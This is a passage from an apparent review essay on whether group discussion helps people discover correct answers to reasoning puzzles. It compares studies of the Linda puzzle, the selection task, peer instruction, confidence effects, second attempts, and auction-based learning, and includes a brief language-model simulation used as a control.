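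In the experiment with adults, Swiss students discussed the following puzzle in groups of three to five. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

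In 11 of the 22 groups analysed, no member had initially answered correctly, and three of these 11 groups found the answer. Every member of those three groups had initially said that it could not be determined, so they could not have succeeded by combining different answers. That explanation is hard to rule out on the selection task, where members may start with different parts of the solution. Somebody must have gone through both possibilities for Linda after handing in the wrong answer, though a second look at the puzzle might have been enough to prompt this, even without discussion.

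Trouche and colleagues also gave three arithmetic problems to French children aged about ten, who worked in groups of four or five. Each problem had a tempting wrong answer. One was a simplified version of a puzzle about how long machines take to make widgets, one came from a mathematics textbook, and one was about a stamp collector who buys and sells. Of the groups without a solver, one of 17 succeeded on the widget problem, six of 14 on the textbook problem, and two of six on the stamp problem. The last count may be off by one, because the reported total of successful groups on that problem is 11, but the figures for groups with and without a solver add up to ten.

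We don't have exact counts for Moshman and Geil's 20 groups, so the table below uses the earlier estimate that about seven of 12 groups without a solver succeeded. If the solo success rate were 19% instead of 9%, the estimate would be about six groups without a solver, of which about one succeeded.

| Study and problem | Groups without a solver | Successful | Success rate | Definition of success |
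|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouche and colleagues, Linda puzzle, adults | 11 | 3 | 27% | Consensus and a correct justification |
| Same study, widget problem, children | 17 | 1 | 6% | Consensus and a correct justification |
| Same study, textbook problem, children | 14 | 6 | 43% | Consensus and a correct justification |
| Same study, stamp problem, children | 6 | 2 | 33% | Consensus and a correct justification |
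| Moshman and Geil, selection task, students | About 12 (estimate) | About 7 (estimate) | About 58% | Correct group answer |
| Karadzhov and colleagues, selection task, online | About 340 (estimate) | About 105 to 130 (estimate) | 30% to 38% | At least one correct final answer |

*DeliChess* (2026) extends the DeliData design to multiple-choice chess puzzles, and its groups also became more accurate after discussion. Counting correct answers that no member had at the start would be less informative there, because a player who switches between the listed moves may pick the right one by luck.

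In Patrick Laughlin's experiments on collective induction, groups tried to work out a hidden rule about playing cards, such as two red cards followed by one black. On each trial, the members first wrote down their own guesses. The group then agreed on one guess and chose a card to test, and the experimenter revealed whether that card fitted the rule. Laughlin called a group's guess "emergent" if no member had written it down on that trial.

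Groups were good at adopting the correct rule once a member had proposed it, but they rarely produced a correct guess that no member had proposed. This looks like strong evidence that groups select answers and seldom build them, though the method may miss some of what discussion contributes. Members wrote their guesses after talking about the earlier trials, so if a comment on the third trial led someone to write down the correct rule on the fourth, the rule counted as that member's own idea. Laughlin's counts also can't be compared directly with the success rates in the table, because they count trials and each group had many.

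### Why the success rates differ

The samples are so small that chance alone could account for many of the differences. With three successes in 11 groups, the true rate for the Linda puzzle could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 61%. For two successes in six groups, the range is 4% to 78%. Across the two experiments by Trouche and colleagues, 12 of the 48 groups without a solver succeeded (25%), but that average covers four quite different problems.

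The difference between the widget and textbook problems is harder to attribute to chance. If groups were equally likely to discover both answers, and the groups were independent, a gap as large as one in 17 against six in 14 would occur only about 3% of the time. The children were the same age and followed the same procedure, so the choice of problem probably matters. The widget problem was also harder for children working alone, with 7% solving it compared with 13% for the textbook problem.

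How much the members disagree at the start may matter too. The 100 DeliData groups that Shao rescored had, on average, about three different initial answers among fewer than four people, and only one group started out unanimous. A member who hears that someone else chose the 7 has a reason to ask why, even if that person's full answer was wrong. Groups given the Linda puzzle often had no such clue, because so many people gave the same wrong answer. They may also have been less inclined to question an answer that everyone shared.

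The setting also differed, since Moshman and Geil's students talked face to face, while the DeliData workers typed to strangers for a few minutes. DeliData's pilot volunteers averaged 39 messages per chat and its paid workers 28, a difference Karadzhov and colleagues attribute to the volunteers' greater dedication. The volunteers also ended up with more correct answers, but they had started with more, so the longer discussions may not have been the cause.

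Group size alone could explain a good part of the gap between the two studies of the selection task. Moshman and Geil's groups had five or six members, while DeliData's had about three. If each person had the same 12% chance of finding the answer after an initial mistake, at least one member would find it in about a third of the DeliData groups and about half of Moshman and Geil's. Larger groups could therefore find the answer more often even if discussion helped each member no more than it did in smaller groups.

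## How does a correct answer spread, and when does a wrong one win?

A group can settle on a wrong answer even when one member has found the right one, because the others still have to accept it. A single solver usually persuades the whole group if the puzzle has a short proof. When nobody can prove who is right, discussion tends to strengthen whatever most members already believed.

### One solver, an ally or a majority

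Psychologists use simple rules to describe how groups settle on an answer. Under "truth wins", the group gets the right answer if at least one member starts with it. Under "truth-supported wins", at least two members must start with it. Under majority rule, more than half must.

Suppose Ana picks the A and the 7 in the selection task, while the other four members of her group pick the A and the 4. Only "truth wins" predicts that the group will choose the A and the 7. If Ben had also started with the A and the 7, "truth-supported wins" would predict that answer too, but majority rule would still predict the A and the 4.

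The table shows how often groups of five randomly chosen people should succeed under each rule:

| Rule | Solvers needed | If 9% of people can solve the problem alone | If 50% can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | 38% | 97% |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 | 7% | 81% |
| Majority rule | 3 | Under 1% | 50% |

On a hard problem, most groups that have a solver have only one (about four in five when the solo success rate is 9%). Groups with exactly one solver are therefore the best test of "truth wins".

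According to Cognition and Culture's *long live the majority*, majority rule fits the results of many group experiments, but on mathematical and logical problems one correct member is usually enough, provided that member can justify the answer ("truth wins"). Solvers who cannot fully prove that they are right seem to need an ally ("truth-supported wins"). *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working alone on problems that required finding a hidden rule. The groups did about as well at finding the correct rule as the second-best of the four individuals. On any one problem, the second-best person is right only if at least two people are, so this is roughly what truth-supported wins predicts.

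The same groups were as good as the best individual at rejecting implausible rules, probably because one counterexample disproves a rule. But several rules may fit all the evidence so far, so a member who has found the correct one may have no way to prove it.

### Why good reasons should spread

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory could explain how one person can win over four. According to the theory, reasoning evolved mainly to help people exchange arguments, not correct their own mistakes in private. It therefore predicts that people will be lazy and biased when they produce reasons, but demanding and fairly objective when they judge other people's (Mercier, *The Argumentative Theory*, 2016).

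Laziness makes sense in a conversation because the listener will raise the objections that matter. In one of Mercier's examples, Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah objects that hers would be longer, and Martin replies that she goes to work only twice a week. To prepare for that objection in advance, he would also have had to prepare for many others that Sarah never raised.

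A person reasoning alone gets no such objections. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people quickly decide that the ball costs 10 cents and then find a weak reason to support that answer. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Someone who hears this argument has good reason to accept it, even from a stranger.

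The theory predicts that discussion will help most when people disagree but have a common interest in getting the answer right. When they already agree, they tend to add reasons for their shared view without examining it closely. A group that starts unanimously wrong should therefore rarely correct itself. Mercier accepts that students sometimes reach a solution none of them would have thought of alone, but writes that arguing in groups mostly spreads and combines their insights.

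The claim about evolution is much harder to test than the claim about how people judge arguments. Someone could accept that people recognise good reasons without accepting that reasoning evolved for this purpose.

### Can a printed argument change people's minds?

Group members who solve a problem might persuade the others by sounding confident rather than by giving good reasons. To test this, Trouche and colleagues presented arguments in print, which removed tone of voice. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris worked on the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. After each problem, they read an argument that an earlier participant had given for either the right answer or the usual wrong one. None of the arguments contained expressions of confidence such as "it's obvious".

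The next experiments used the Linda puzzle, in which people work out whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one without knowing whether Linda is married. The 215 people in the main online experiment each read one argument against their own answer. In a follow-up, people read arguments for both answers. In another, they read one of ten arguments written by earlier participants. The researchers had picked these at random, five for each answer.

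| Experiment | Switched from the wrong answer to the right one | Switched from the right answer to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball and similar problems | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
| Linda puzzle, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Linda puzzle, arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 of 5 |
| Linda puzzle, randomly chosen arguments | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |

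Most people who changed their answer to the Linda puzzle had understood the argument. In the main online experiment, 62 of the 65 who changed could give a correct justification afterwards.

Trouche and colleagues also checked whether people had switched because of the wording of the arguments or because they learned that somebody disagreed with them. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which made "cannot be determined" the right answer. People then read the same two arguments as before, although the argument for "yes" no longer worked. Only one of the 26 people who had answered "cannot be determined" switched, compared with 42% in the original version. This is the clearest evidence that readers responded to the logic.

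People's confidence did not predict who would switch. Among those who were wrong in the main online experiment, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who rated the reason for their wrong answer highly were more likely to switch than those who rated it lower (46% against 30%). The researchers suggest that the argument gave some readers a sudden insight before they could think of objections.

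Even so, at least half of the people who were wrong kept their answer after reading one argument. In a conversation, they could have asked about the step they didn't follow and heard the explanation again in different words.

### One solver against the rest

Solvers were better at persuading their groups face to face. When the Swiss students discussed the Linda puzzle, 11 of the 22 groups analyzed included a solver, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of these groups, a single solver won over members who had all given the same wrong answer. Those five groups would have failed under majority rule, and also under "truth-supported wins", in which a right answer prevails only if at least two members start with it.

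The solvers tended to be slightly more confident than the other students, but this cannot fully explain their success. In four of the 11 groups, the most confident member was not a solver, and in two the solvers were on average no more confident than the others. The right answer still won in all of these groups.

The perfect record of 11 out of 11 depends on excluding one group. A member of that group had found the right answer, but the group rejected it, arguing that "married" and "not married" do not cover everyone. A widower or a person in a civil union might not clearly fit either. Trouche and colleagues left the group out because its members understood the logic and had a defensible objection to the wording. Counting it as a failure would change the record to 11 out of 12. Even the perfect record is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, so the experiment shows only that solvers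 who can explain this puzzle usually win.

In the DeliData chats, by contrast, a lone solver convinced at least one other member in only 35% of cases, though those groups had just a few minutes to type and did not have to agree.

The type of problem also mattered in the experiment with ten-year-olds. On the widget and textbook problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a solver adopted the right answer, including 11 of the 12 in which a solver was not the most confident member. On the stamp problem, only 8 of the 13 groups with a solver adopted it. Where the solvers were on average no more confident than the others in their group, the right answer won in one of four groups on the stamp problem, compared with nine of ten on the other two problems.

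In the stamp problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, because the collector spends €140 and receives €160. The tempting wrong answer is €10, which comes from counting a €10 gain on the first sale, a €10 loss when the collector pays €80 for a stamp he had sold for €70, and a €10 gain on the second sale.

A child can get the right answer by adding and subtracting the payments without being able to explain why the supposed loss should not count. Trouche and colleagues suggest this is why the solvers were less persuasive. Sander and Mathieu had found that 46% of undergraduates gave the tempting answer to a problem of this kind, but only 12% did so when the problem involved two different objects, because the second purchase is then less easily mistaken for a loss on the first sale.

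If this explanation is right, a solver sometimes needs to show why the popular answer is wrong as well as why their own is correct. The difference between the problems could still be partly chance, since there were so few groups, but Johnson and Torcivia found a similar pattern among pairs of adults in 1967.

### When confidence counts for more

Other experiments suggest that confidence can affect which answer people adopt, even on problems with a clear proof. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and seven of 12 did so when it was wrong.

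The seven failures would be less surprising if neither partner had been right in some of those pairs. But as Trouche and colleagues acknowledge, Zarnoth and Sniezek's statistical analysis found that confidence affected influence beyond what its link with being right could explain. Zarnoth and Sniezek even found that confidence predicted influence better on intellective tasks than on judgmental ones.

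Confidence can also determine whether the others hear the right answer at all. In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that members who had solved a problem were more likely to show the others how when they were in the minority. This should help the right answer win, since outnumbered solvers have the most need to explain it. But according to Trouche and colleagues, the same research found that members who were alone in having the right answer tended to keep quiet if they were not very confident. Being outnumbered may therefore prompt solvers to speak only if they feel sure enough. Groups were also more likely to go through the solution together when they had a goal that encouraged members to learn.

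Low confidence can also be a sign that someone guessed. If an experiment counts lucky guessers as solvers, it can seem that they fail to persuade others because they lack confidence, when they actually lack an explanation. Trouche and colleagues left guessers out, so their results show how well a correct answer spreads from someone who understands it. Groups outside the laboratory also include people who are right by luck or can't explain why they are right.

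Good arguments can also lead people to a wrong answer when they lack a concept they need. In 1993, Levin and Druyan found that discussion made 13-year-olds worse at a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which is how fast something turns. Trouche and colleagues point out that children who had never come across this distinction could have had sensible reasons for the wrong answer. Their classmates might then have been right to find those reasons more convincing.

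### When discussion strengthens the wrong answer

Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, studied questions whose answers people can argue for but cannot prove to each other. In one of his two experiments, 40 pairs of students answered true-or-false geography questions alone, then agreed on joint answers, then answered alone again. Most people get some of these questions wrong. For example, they tend to think Lima is west of Miami, when it is slightly east.

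| Type of question | Correct alone | Correct together | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people are right | 79% | 89% | 83% |
| Most people are wrong | 34% | 21% | 26% |

Discussion strengthened the more popular answer in both cases. It also made the students more confident when they were wrong. On the misleading questions that pairs got wrong, average confidence rose from 80% for individual answers to 84% for joint ones. Koriat found the same pattern when another 40 pairs judged which of two irregular lines was longer.

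This is partly because the more confident partner tends to prevail. When partners disagreed about geography, the pair chose the more confident partner's answer 65% of the time. On misleading questions, people who are wrong tend to be more confident. But discussion had a stronger effect than confidence alone would predict. Across both experiments, pairs answered more of the straightforward questions correctly, and fewer of the misleading ones, than they would have by always following the more confident partner.

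Koriat's explanation is that people base their answers on a few clues from a pool that most of them share. Suppose two-thirds of the clues about a question point to the wrong answer. Someone who thinks of three clues at random and goes with the majority will be wrong 74% of the time. If three people each think of three different clues and go with the majority of all nine, they will be wrong 86% of the time. The extra clues make an error more likely because they come from the same misleading pool. If two-thirds of the clues pointed to the right answer, combining them in the same way would raise accuracy from 74% to 86%.

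These results are compatible with the experiments on the Linda puzzle. Most people start out wrong on that puzzle too, but when one member solves it, the rest of the group can check the reasoning for themselves. Koriat's students could not check their answers by looking at a map or measuring the lines. A student who was right about Lima could say little more than that they remembered it that way.

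Groups may find it hard to tell when a question is misleading. According to Koriat, people fail to identify such questions even after a warning that most people get some of them wrong. If a group knows only that its members agree and feel surer after talking, it has little evidence that it is right.

### Pairs in the classroom

Many university teachers use a method called peer instruction, in which students answer a multiple-choice question alone, discuss it with a neighbour and answer it again. Tullis and Goldstone (2020) studied 208 students in six university classes, using 86 questions about the course material. The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 10 before and after each discussion.

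The share of correct answers rose from 64% to 72%. Students corrected 28% of their wrong answers and gave up 5% of their right ones. Tullis and Goldstone also cite earlier results from Crouch and Mazur in physics, Giuliodori and colleagues in physiology, and Morgan and Wakefield:

| Study | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Crouch and Mazur | 59% | 13% |
| Giuliodori and colleagues | 57% | 7% |
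| Morgan and Wakefield | 41% | 18% |
| Tullis and Goldstone | 28% | 5% |

In all four studies, students changed a much larger share of their wrong answers to right ones than of their right answers to wrong ones. But the correction rates do not directly measure how persuasive the students with right answers were, because they also depend on how many students with wrong answers had a partner who was right.

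Tullis and Goldstone compared students' final answers with what two simple rules would have produced. If each pair had always adopted the more confident partner's answer, 69% of the final answers would have been correct. If every student with the correct answer had convinced their partner, a rule called "truth wins", 80% would have been. The actual figure was 72%, so students did slightly better than by following confidence, but they improved only about half as much as they would have under truth wins.

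When partners disagreed, being right still multiplied a student's odds of keeping their answer by about 4.5, after controlling for both partners' confidence. Each extra point of the student's own confidence on the ten-point scale multiplied those odds by 1.25, so being right had almost as large an effect as seven extra points of confidence.

Tullis and Goldstone conclude that discussion helped students choose the right answer by prompting them to create new knowledge. Comparing a pair with its more confident partner provides only weak evidence for this, since the pair can do better just by recognising the better of its two initial answers. Pairs in which both partners started out wrong are a better test.

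Tullis and Goldstone also report that students whose partners agreed with them changed their answers less than 3% of the time. This seems to leave little room for discovery, but about three-quarters of these students were already right and had no reason to change. The published percentages allow a rough estimate for those who had agreed on a wrong answer:

1. Out of every 1,000 initial answers, 360 were wrong. For 43% of these, or about 155, the partner had given the same wrong answer. For the other 205, the partner had given a different answer.
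2. Students corrected 28% of the 360 wrong answers, or about 101.
3. They corrected 42% of the 205 wrong answers on which their partner disagreed, or about 86.
4. This leaves about 15 corrections among the 155 students who had shared a wrong answer with their partner, or roughly one in ten.

About one correction in seven therefore came from a pair that had agreed on a wrong answer. A few more may have come from pairs with two different wrong answers. But most corrections came from students whose partners disagreed with them, and the partner had been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. The spread of existing answers could explain most of the improvement.

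Some of the 15 corrections may also have been lucky guesses or have come from rereading the question. In Koriat's geography experiment, partners who had given the same answer switched together about 10% of the time, and he notes that people sometimes change their answers to such questions without any discussion.

The students may have developed new reasoning for correct answers they already had. Someone might choose the right option on a hunch and work out the reason only while explaining it to a partner. Counting correct answers before and after the discussion cannot detect this. The confidence ratings fit this possibility, because confidence rose more when partners had agreed on a right answer than when they had agreed on a wrong one.

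## Would people have improved without talking?

People who answer a question twice may do better the second time even without talking to anyone in between. They have had longer to think, being asked again may make them suspect that their first answer was wrong, and changing an answer gives them another chance to guess correctly. A study that only compares answers before and after a discussion mixes these effects with those of the discussion. To separate them, researchers need a comparison group whose members answer, spend the same amount of time on the problem alone, and answer again.

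Karadzhov and colleagues did not include a condition without discussion in DeliData. About a third of the groups in which no member started with the correct answer went on to find it, but some of them might have done so without the chat.

### How small individual gains add up

If 5% of the people who get the selection task wrong would correct themselves on a second attempt alone, 14% (1 − 0.95^3) of three-person groups whose members all start out wrong would end up with at least one correct answer without any discussion. For groups of 3.16 people, the average size in DeliData, the figure is 15%.

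The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that one person corrects the error alone | Groups of 3.16 with a new correct answer | Groups of five with a new correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 5% | 15% | 23% |
| 10% | 28% | 41% |

At 2%, second attempts would explain a small part of DeliData's estimated success rate of 30% to 38%. At 10%, they would explain most of it, and at about 12%, the rate considered earlier, they would explain all of it.

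The same reasoning applies to the Linda puzzle. In the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, three of the 11 groups without a solver got it right. If each member of a four-person group had a 5% chance of working out the answer alone on a second look, 19% of groups would succeed without talking. Three or more of the 11 groups would then succeed about a third of the time.

DeliData's totals suggest that people were not all solving the puzzle again on their own. Groups that started without a solver had about 1,100 members in total, and roughly 200 of them ended up with the correct answer. If each had found it independently, nearly half of the groups would have had at least one correct member. Only about a third did, and those groups averaged between one and a half and two correct members. The correct answers were clustered, probably because the first person in a group to find the answer often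 passed it on. But that person may still have found it just by looking at the cards again.

### A puzzle with few possible answers

A lucky guess is more likely on the selection task than its difficulty suggests. A person can turn over or leave each of the four cards, so there are only 16 possible responses. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) developed a statistical model to account for how often people give each one. Someone who gives up a wrong selection and picks at random from the 14 others that include at least one card has a 7% chance of being right.

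People who have thought about the puzzle can guess better than that. Someone who chose the A and the 4 might begin to suspect a trick but remain sure that the answer is two cards, one of them the A. That leaves only the A with the K and the A with the 7, so a random choice between them is right half the time. If one person in five reacted like this, 10% would correct their answer without understanding why the 7 matters. The warning in DeliData's instructions could easily have prompted this reaction.

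A discussion might also help mainly by supplying a hint. One member may ask what would prove the rule false, and that may be all the others need. An experimenter can give a similar hint, known as a falsification cue, to people working alone. In *Falsification cueing in collective reasoning*, Augustinova (2008) compared how well groups and individuals use such a cue on the selection task. If the cue helped individuals as much as a discussion does, the content of the hint would matter more than the exchange. If groups gained more from the cue than individuals did, their members would have to be doing something more with it together.

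One older result is harder to attribute to second attempts. Ten of Moshman and Geil's groups went straight into discussion, and seven solved the puzzle. This was their first attempt, as it was for the people who worked alone. If groups had succeeded only when they included someone able to solve the puzzle alone, seven or more would have succeeded by chance about 6% of the time. However, a group's first attempt may include several answers that it proposed and rejected before settling on one.

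### Silent reflection compared with discussion

Research on peer instruction often lacks a comparison with people who work alone. In *Mazur's Peer Instruction in Medical Education*, Aldalou, Kizer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies from medical and dental schools. Eleven were quasi-experiments, which most often gave a single group of students the same test before and after. Only four were randomised trials. The reviewers caution that natural change may explain part of the gains in before-and-after studies.

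One of the four trials addresses the second-attempt objection. Versteeg, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts*, studied 317 first-year medical students in Leiden. The students read a summary of two concepts, resistance and compliance, and then worked alone to answer multiple-choice questions about them. Some seminar groups then split into random pairs to discuss their answers to the questions on one concept. In the other groups, students reflected on their answers in silence, using the summary to explain the material to themselves. Everyone then answered the same questions again, alone.

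The share of correct answers rose from 35% to 43% among students who reflected in silence and from 39% to 52% among those who talked. The difference between these gains was statistically significant, but silent students still improved about 60% as much as those who talked. Without the silent group for comparison, the whole 13-point gain would have looked like an effect of discussion.

The results for wrong answers say more about where the extra gain came from:

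| What the student did between attempts | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Reflected in silence | 22% |
| Talked to a partner who was also wrong | 19% |
| Talked to a partner who was right | 63% |

Talking to someone who had the right answer almost tripled the correction rate, while talking to someone who was also wrong helped no more than thinking alone. On these questions, discussion's advantage in correcting errors seems to have come almost entirely from students who already knew the answer.

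Versteeg and colleagues give more weight to the pairs in which both partners started wrong. Of the pairs that had given the same wrong answer, 14% ended with both partners correct and another 12% with one correct. For pairs that had given two different wrong answers, the figures were 18% and 10%. The researchers see these successes as support for "co-construction", in which partners build on each other's reasoning to reach something new.

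If two students each have a 22% chance of correcting an error alone, as the silent students did, at least one of them will do so 39% of the time, and both will about 5% of the time. Real pairs produced at least one correct answer only 26% to 28% of the time, but two correct answers 14% to 18% of the time. So talking made partners more likely to both end up right, but did not make it more likely that at least one of them would. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pairs, because two wrong answers are more common on hard questions, which silent students would also have corrected less often. Even so, there is no sign here that discussion between two students who were wrong led to extra discoveries.

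Versteeg and colleagues also argue that if pairs did better only because one partner knew the answer, discussion should have helped less on hard questions, where fewer students had a partner who was right. They found a benefit on every question, but it could still have been smaller on the hard ones, and each seminar had only four questions.

Discussion may also have helped students keep right answers. They kept 81% of them after silent reflection, and the paper reports higher figures for both kinds of pair. It is unclear how much the partner mattered, because the figures conflict. One figure has students with a wrong partner keeping 95% of their right answers. But both partners ended up wrong in 20% of the pairs with one right answer, so at most 80% of the students who started out right in those pairs kept their answer.

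The silent condition demanded more than answering twice, since students had a summary to consult and were told to explain the material to themselves. Their 22% is therefore not a good estimate of how many people would correct themselves on the selection task. The researchers could not guarantee that every student in the silent condition generated explanations, or that every pair spent its time discussing the questions.

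Speaking may also affect people's thinking even if nobody replies. To isolate this effect, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2018), in *Silence Is Golden*, gave 20 verbal puzzles to 156 people, who worked alone in silence, alone while thinking aloud, or in talking pairs. They then formed nominal pairs from people who had worked alone in the same way. A difference between the two kinds of nominal pair can only come from putting thoughts into words, while a difference between talking pairs and people who thought aloud alone must involve the partner. The study started from the finding that interacting groups have often done worse than nominal groups.

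Interaction sometimes helps even after a strict correction for what two people would achieve separately. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* describes an experiment by Brennan and Enns in which people searched a picture of more than 80 objects and reported how many targets it contained, both alone and with a friend. The researchers used the solo times to calculate how fast two people would be if they searched independently. Real pairs were faster than that, and close friends gained the most. But the pairs were only faster at a task that either person could have completed alone, so the experiment does not show that pairs find answers neither partner could reach.

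### Hiding the messages in a simulation

A computer simulation can cleanly separate the effect of solving a problem again from the effect of exchanging ideas. Shao replayed 100 DeliData discussions with language models, giving each simulated participant the initial answer of one real person. In one version, participants could read each other's messages. In the other, the messages were hidden, so each participant solved the puzzle again alone. With the model in chat mode, full agreement rose from 31% of the simulated groups when messages were hidden to 87% when they were visible, and agreement on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% to 32%. In a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering, agreement was already 91% without messages and rose only to 100%, so most of it did not depend on exchange. The simulation illustrates how such a control works, but it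 is not evidence about people, because language models can solve this well-known puzzle far more often than people can, and the simulated groups agreed much more often than the human groups they were based on.

### Learning the answer in an auction

People can also learn to solve the selection task from others without cooperative discussion. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced face-to-face groups with auctions in which participants competed for the cards. Participants learned as much as people do in ordinary group discussion, and they applied what they had learned to new reasoning problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to feedback on how much each participant had earned and to the pooling of information among bidders.

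A later paper, Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues (2010), in *Teams Make You Smarter*, describes how an auction of this kind works:

1. Each bidder receives 500 units of experimental money.
2. For 60 seconds, bidders make offers for any of the 15 possible combinations of the four cards. Four copies of each card are for sale.
3. A computer accepts the set of offers that brings in the most money.
4. Each bidder earns 200 units for every pair of correct cards, whatever other cards the bidder holds.
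5. Bidders learn what they have earned, and the next round begins.

A bidder could use this feedback to find the correct pair in a few rounds without understanding the rule. Someone who buys only the equivalents of the A and the 4 earns nothing and learns that the most popular answer is wrong. Someone who buys all four cards earns a dividend and can then leave out one card at a time to see when the dividend stops.

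An earlier set of experiments shows how much the feedback matters. Budescu and Maciejovsky (2004), in *The Effect of Monetary Feedback and Information Spillovers on Cognitive Errors*, had 96 students solve the selection task alone and then trade the cards in markets of eight people. After each of 16 three-minute trading periods, the students learned what their cards had earned. When they solved the puzzle alone again, 67 (70%) got it right, up from 16 (17%) before trading. Moshman and Geil's discussion groups had about the same success rate.

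When the researchers removed the feedback, trading prices reflected the usual mistakes. Traders again valued the even number more than the odd one.

People can therefore improve a lot without discussion. But DeliData's participants might not have improved as much without their chats, because nobody told them during the discussion whether they were right. The more relevant comparison for them is with people who had plenty of time and no feedback.

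Budescu and Maciejovsky came close to providing one in their last experiment, which ran 30 one-minute auctions with four bidders each and gave no feedback on earnings until the end. In some auctions, the researchers had told one or two of the bidders the correct answer. Everyone could see which cards the others were bidding on, but not why. The table shows how many of the people who had initially been wrong, and whom nobody had told the answer, then solved the puzzle alone:

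| Bidders who knew the answer | Others who corrected their answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| One | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Two | 2 of 12 (17%) |

In the auctions without an informed bidder, people had half an hour with the cards, a €4 reward for a correct answer, and a second attempt. Only one in 24 corrected the mistake, which is close to the 5% assumed earlier. At that rate, about 13% of DeliData's groups without a solver would have found the answer through second attempts alone, well below the estimated third.

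But the sample is too small to settle the question. One success in 24 is compatible with a true rate as high as 21%, which would be more than enough to explain all of DeliData's new correct answers. These people also weren't really working alone. They spent the half hour watching others bid on the wrong cards, which may have strengthened their original belief.

The other two rows bear on whether people can pick up a correct answer without hearing the reasons for it. The rising percentages suggest that some can, but with only five successes in total, the increase could easily be due to chance. Of the 30 people who bid against someone who knew the answer, 26 still got the puzzle wrong. By contrast, 39% to 49% of the people who got the Linda puzzle wrong corrected their answer after reading the arguments that Trouche and colleagues gave them. The puzzles and procedures differ too much for an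 exact comparison, and the bidders did not know whose bids to trust, but people seem to learn much more easily from reasons than from bids.

### Adding a partner to the auction

*Teams Make You Smarter* comes closest to holding everything constant except the talk. Maciejovsky and colleagues ran auctions in which the four bidders were either individuals or teams of two who could discuss the problem. Both kinds of bidder received the same feedback over the same number of rounds. Afterwards, everyone worked alone on eight new versions of the selection task, with the correct cards in different positions. Among people who had failed the task at the start, the average scores on the new problems were as follows:

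| Length of the auction | Had bid alone | Had bid in a team |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 28% | 56% |
| 30 rounds | 43% | 52% |

In a ten-round experiment, students who had worked with a partner did twice as well as those who had worked alone. In a separate 30-round experiment, the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments used different students, but the pattern suggests that discussion mainly speeds up learning and that people working alone can make up much of the difference with more time and good feedback.

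Some of the team advantage must have come from partners who already knew the answer. In the ten-round experiment, 29% of team members had solved the task at the start, so someone who had failed had roughly that chance of being paired with a solver. If everyone with such a partner had then solved all eight new problems, and everyone else had done only as well as people who bid alone, the average would have been 48%, still below the 56% that team members achieved. This leaves some room for ideas that neither partner had at the start, but the eight-point difference could easily be chance, because fewer than 60 people in the team condition had initially failed, and about half as many among those who bid alone. Each team auction also involved eight people instead of four, so there were more solvers whose bids the others could follow.

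## Do people understand the answer they end up with?

Someone can leave a discussion with the right answer without understanding why it is right. Researchers check for this with a transfer test, in which each person works alone on a new problem with the same structure but different details. In the selection task, for example, the new rule might be about colours and shapes. Someone who understood that only a card that could break the rule needs turning should often solve this version too, while someone who only learned to pick the A and the 7 won't know which cards to turn.

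Trouche and colleagues wrote such a test for the Linda puzzle. In one of the new problems, the person on the second floor has no dog and the person on the fourth floor has one. The question is whether someone without a dog lives just below someone with a dog. The answer is yes, whether or not the person on the third floor has a dog. The reasoning is the same as in the Linda puzzle, but the similarity isn't obvious from the wording.

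People may pass a transfer test by guessing or by repeating a procedure they don't understand, and people who do understand may fail because the new problem is harder than it looks. Trouche and colleagues set aside the transfer results in one of their online experiments because all but one of the people who had solved the original puzzle unaided failed the new one.

### A new question in a genetics class

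Smith, Wood and colleagues (2009) report the best-known test of this kind in *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions*. They wrote 16 pairs of multiple-choice questions for an undergraduate genetics course in Colorado and analysed the answers of 350 students. The two questions in each pair tested the same concept with different stories. Students answered one question before and after discussing it, as usual in peer instruction, and then answered the other alone before the instructor revealed any answers.

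Bruff (2009) reports in *Article*, a commentary on the study, that 52% of the first votes were right, 68% were right after discussion, and 73% were right on the new question. If many students had simply copied a neighbour, the score should have fallen on the new question, where they had nobody to copy.

Porter, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Instruction*, repeated the experiment in two computing courses with 51 and 45 students. The table shows how many students got the new question right, depending on how they had voted on the original one:

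| Votes on the original question | Genetics | Computer architecture | Theory of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 90% | 76% | 62% |
| Wrong, then right after discussion | 77% | 68% | 53% |
| Wrong both times | 44% | 40% | 28% |

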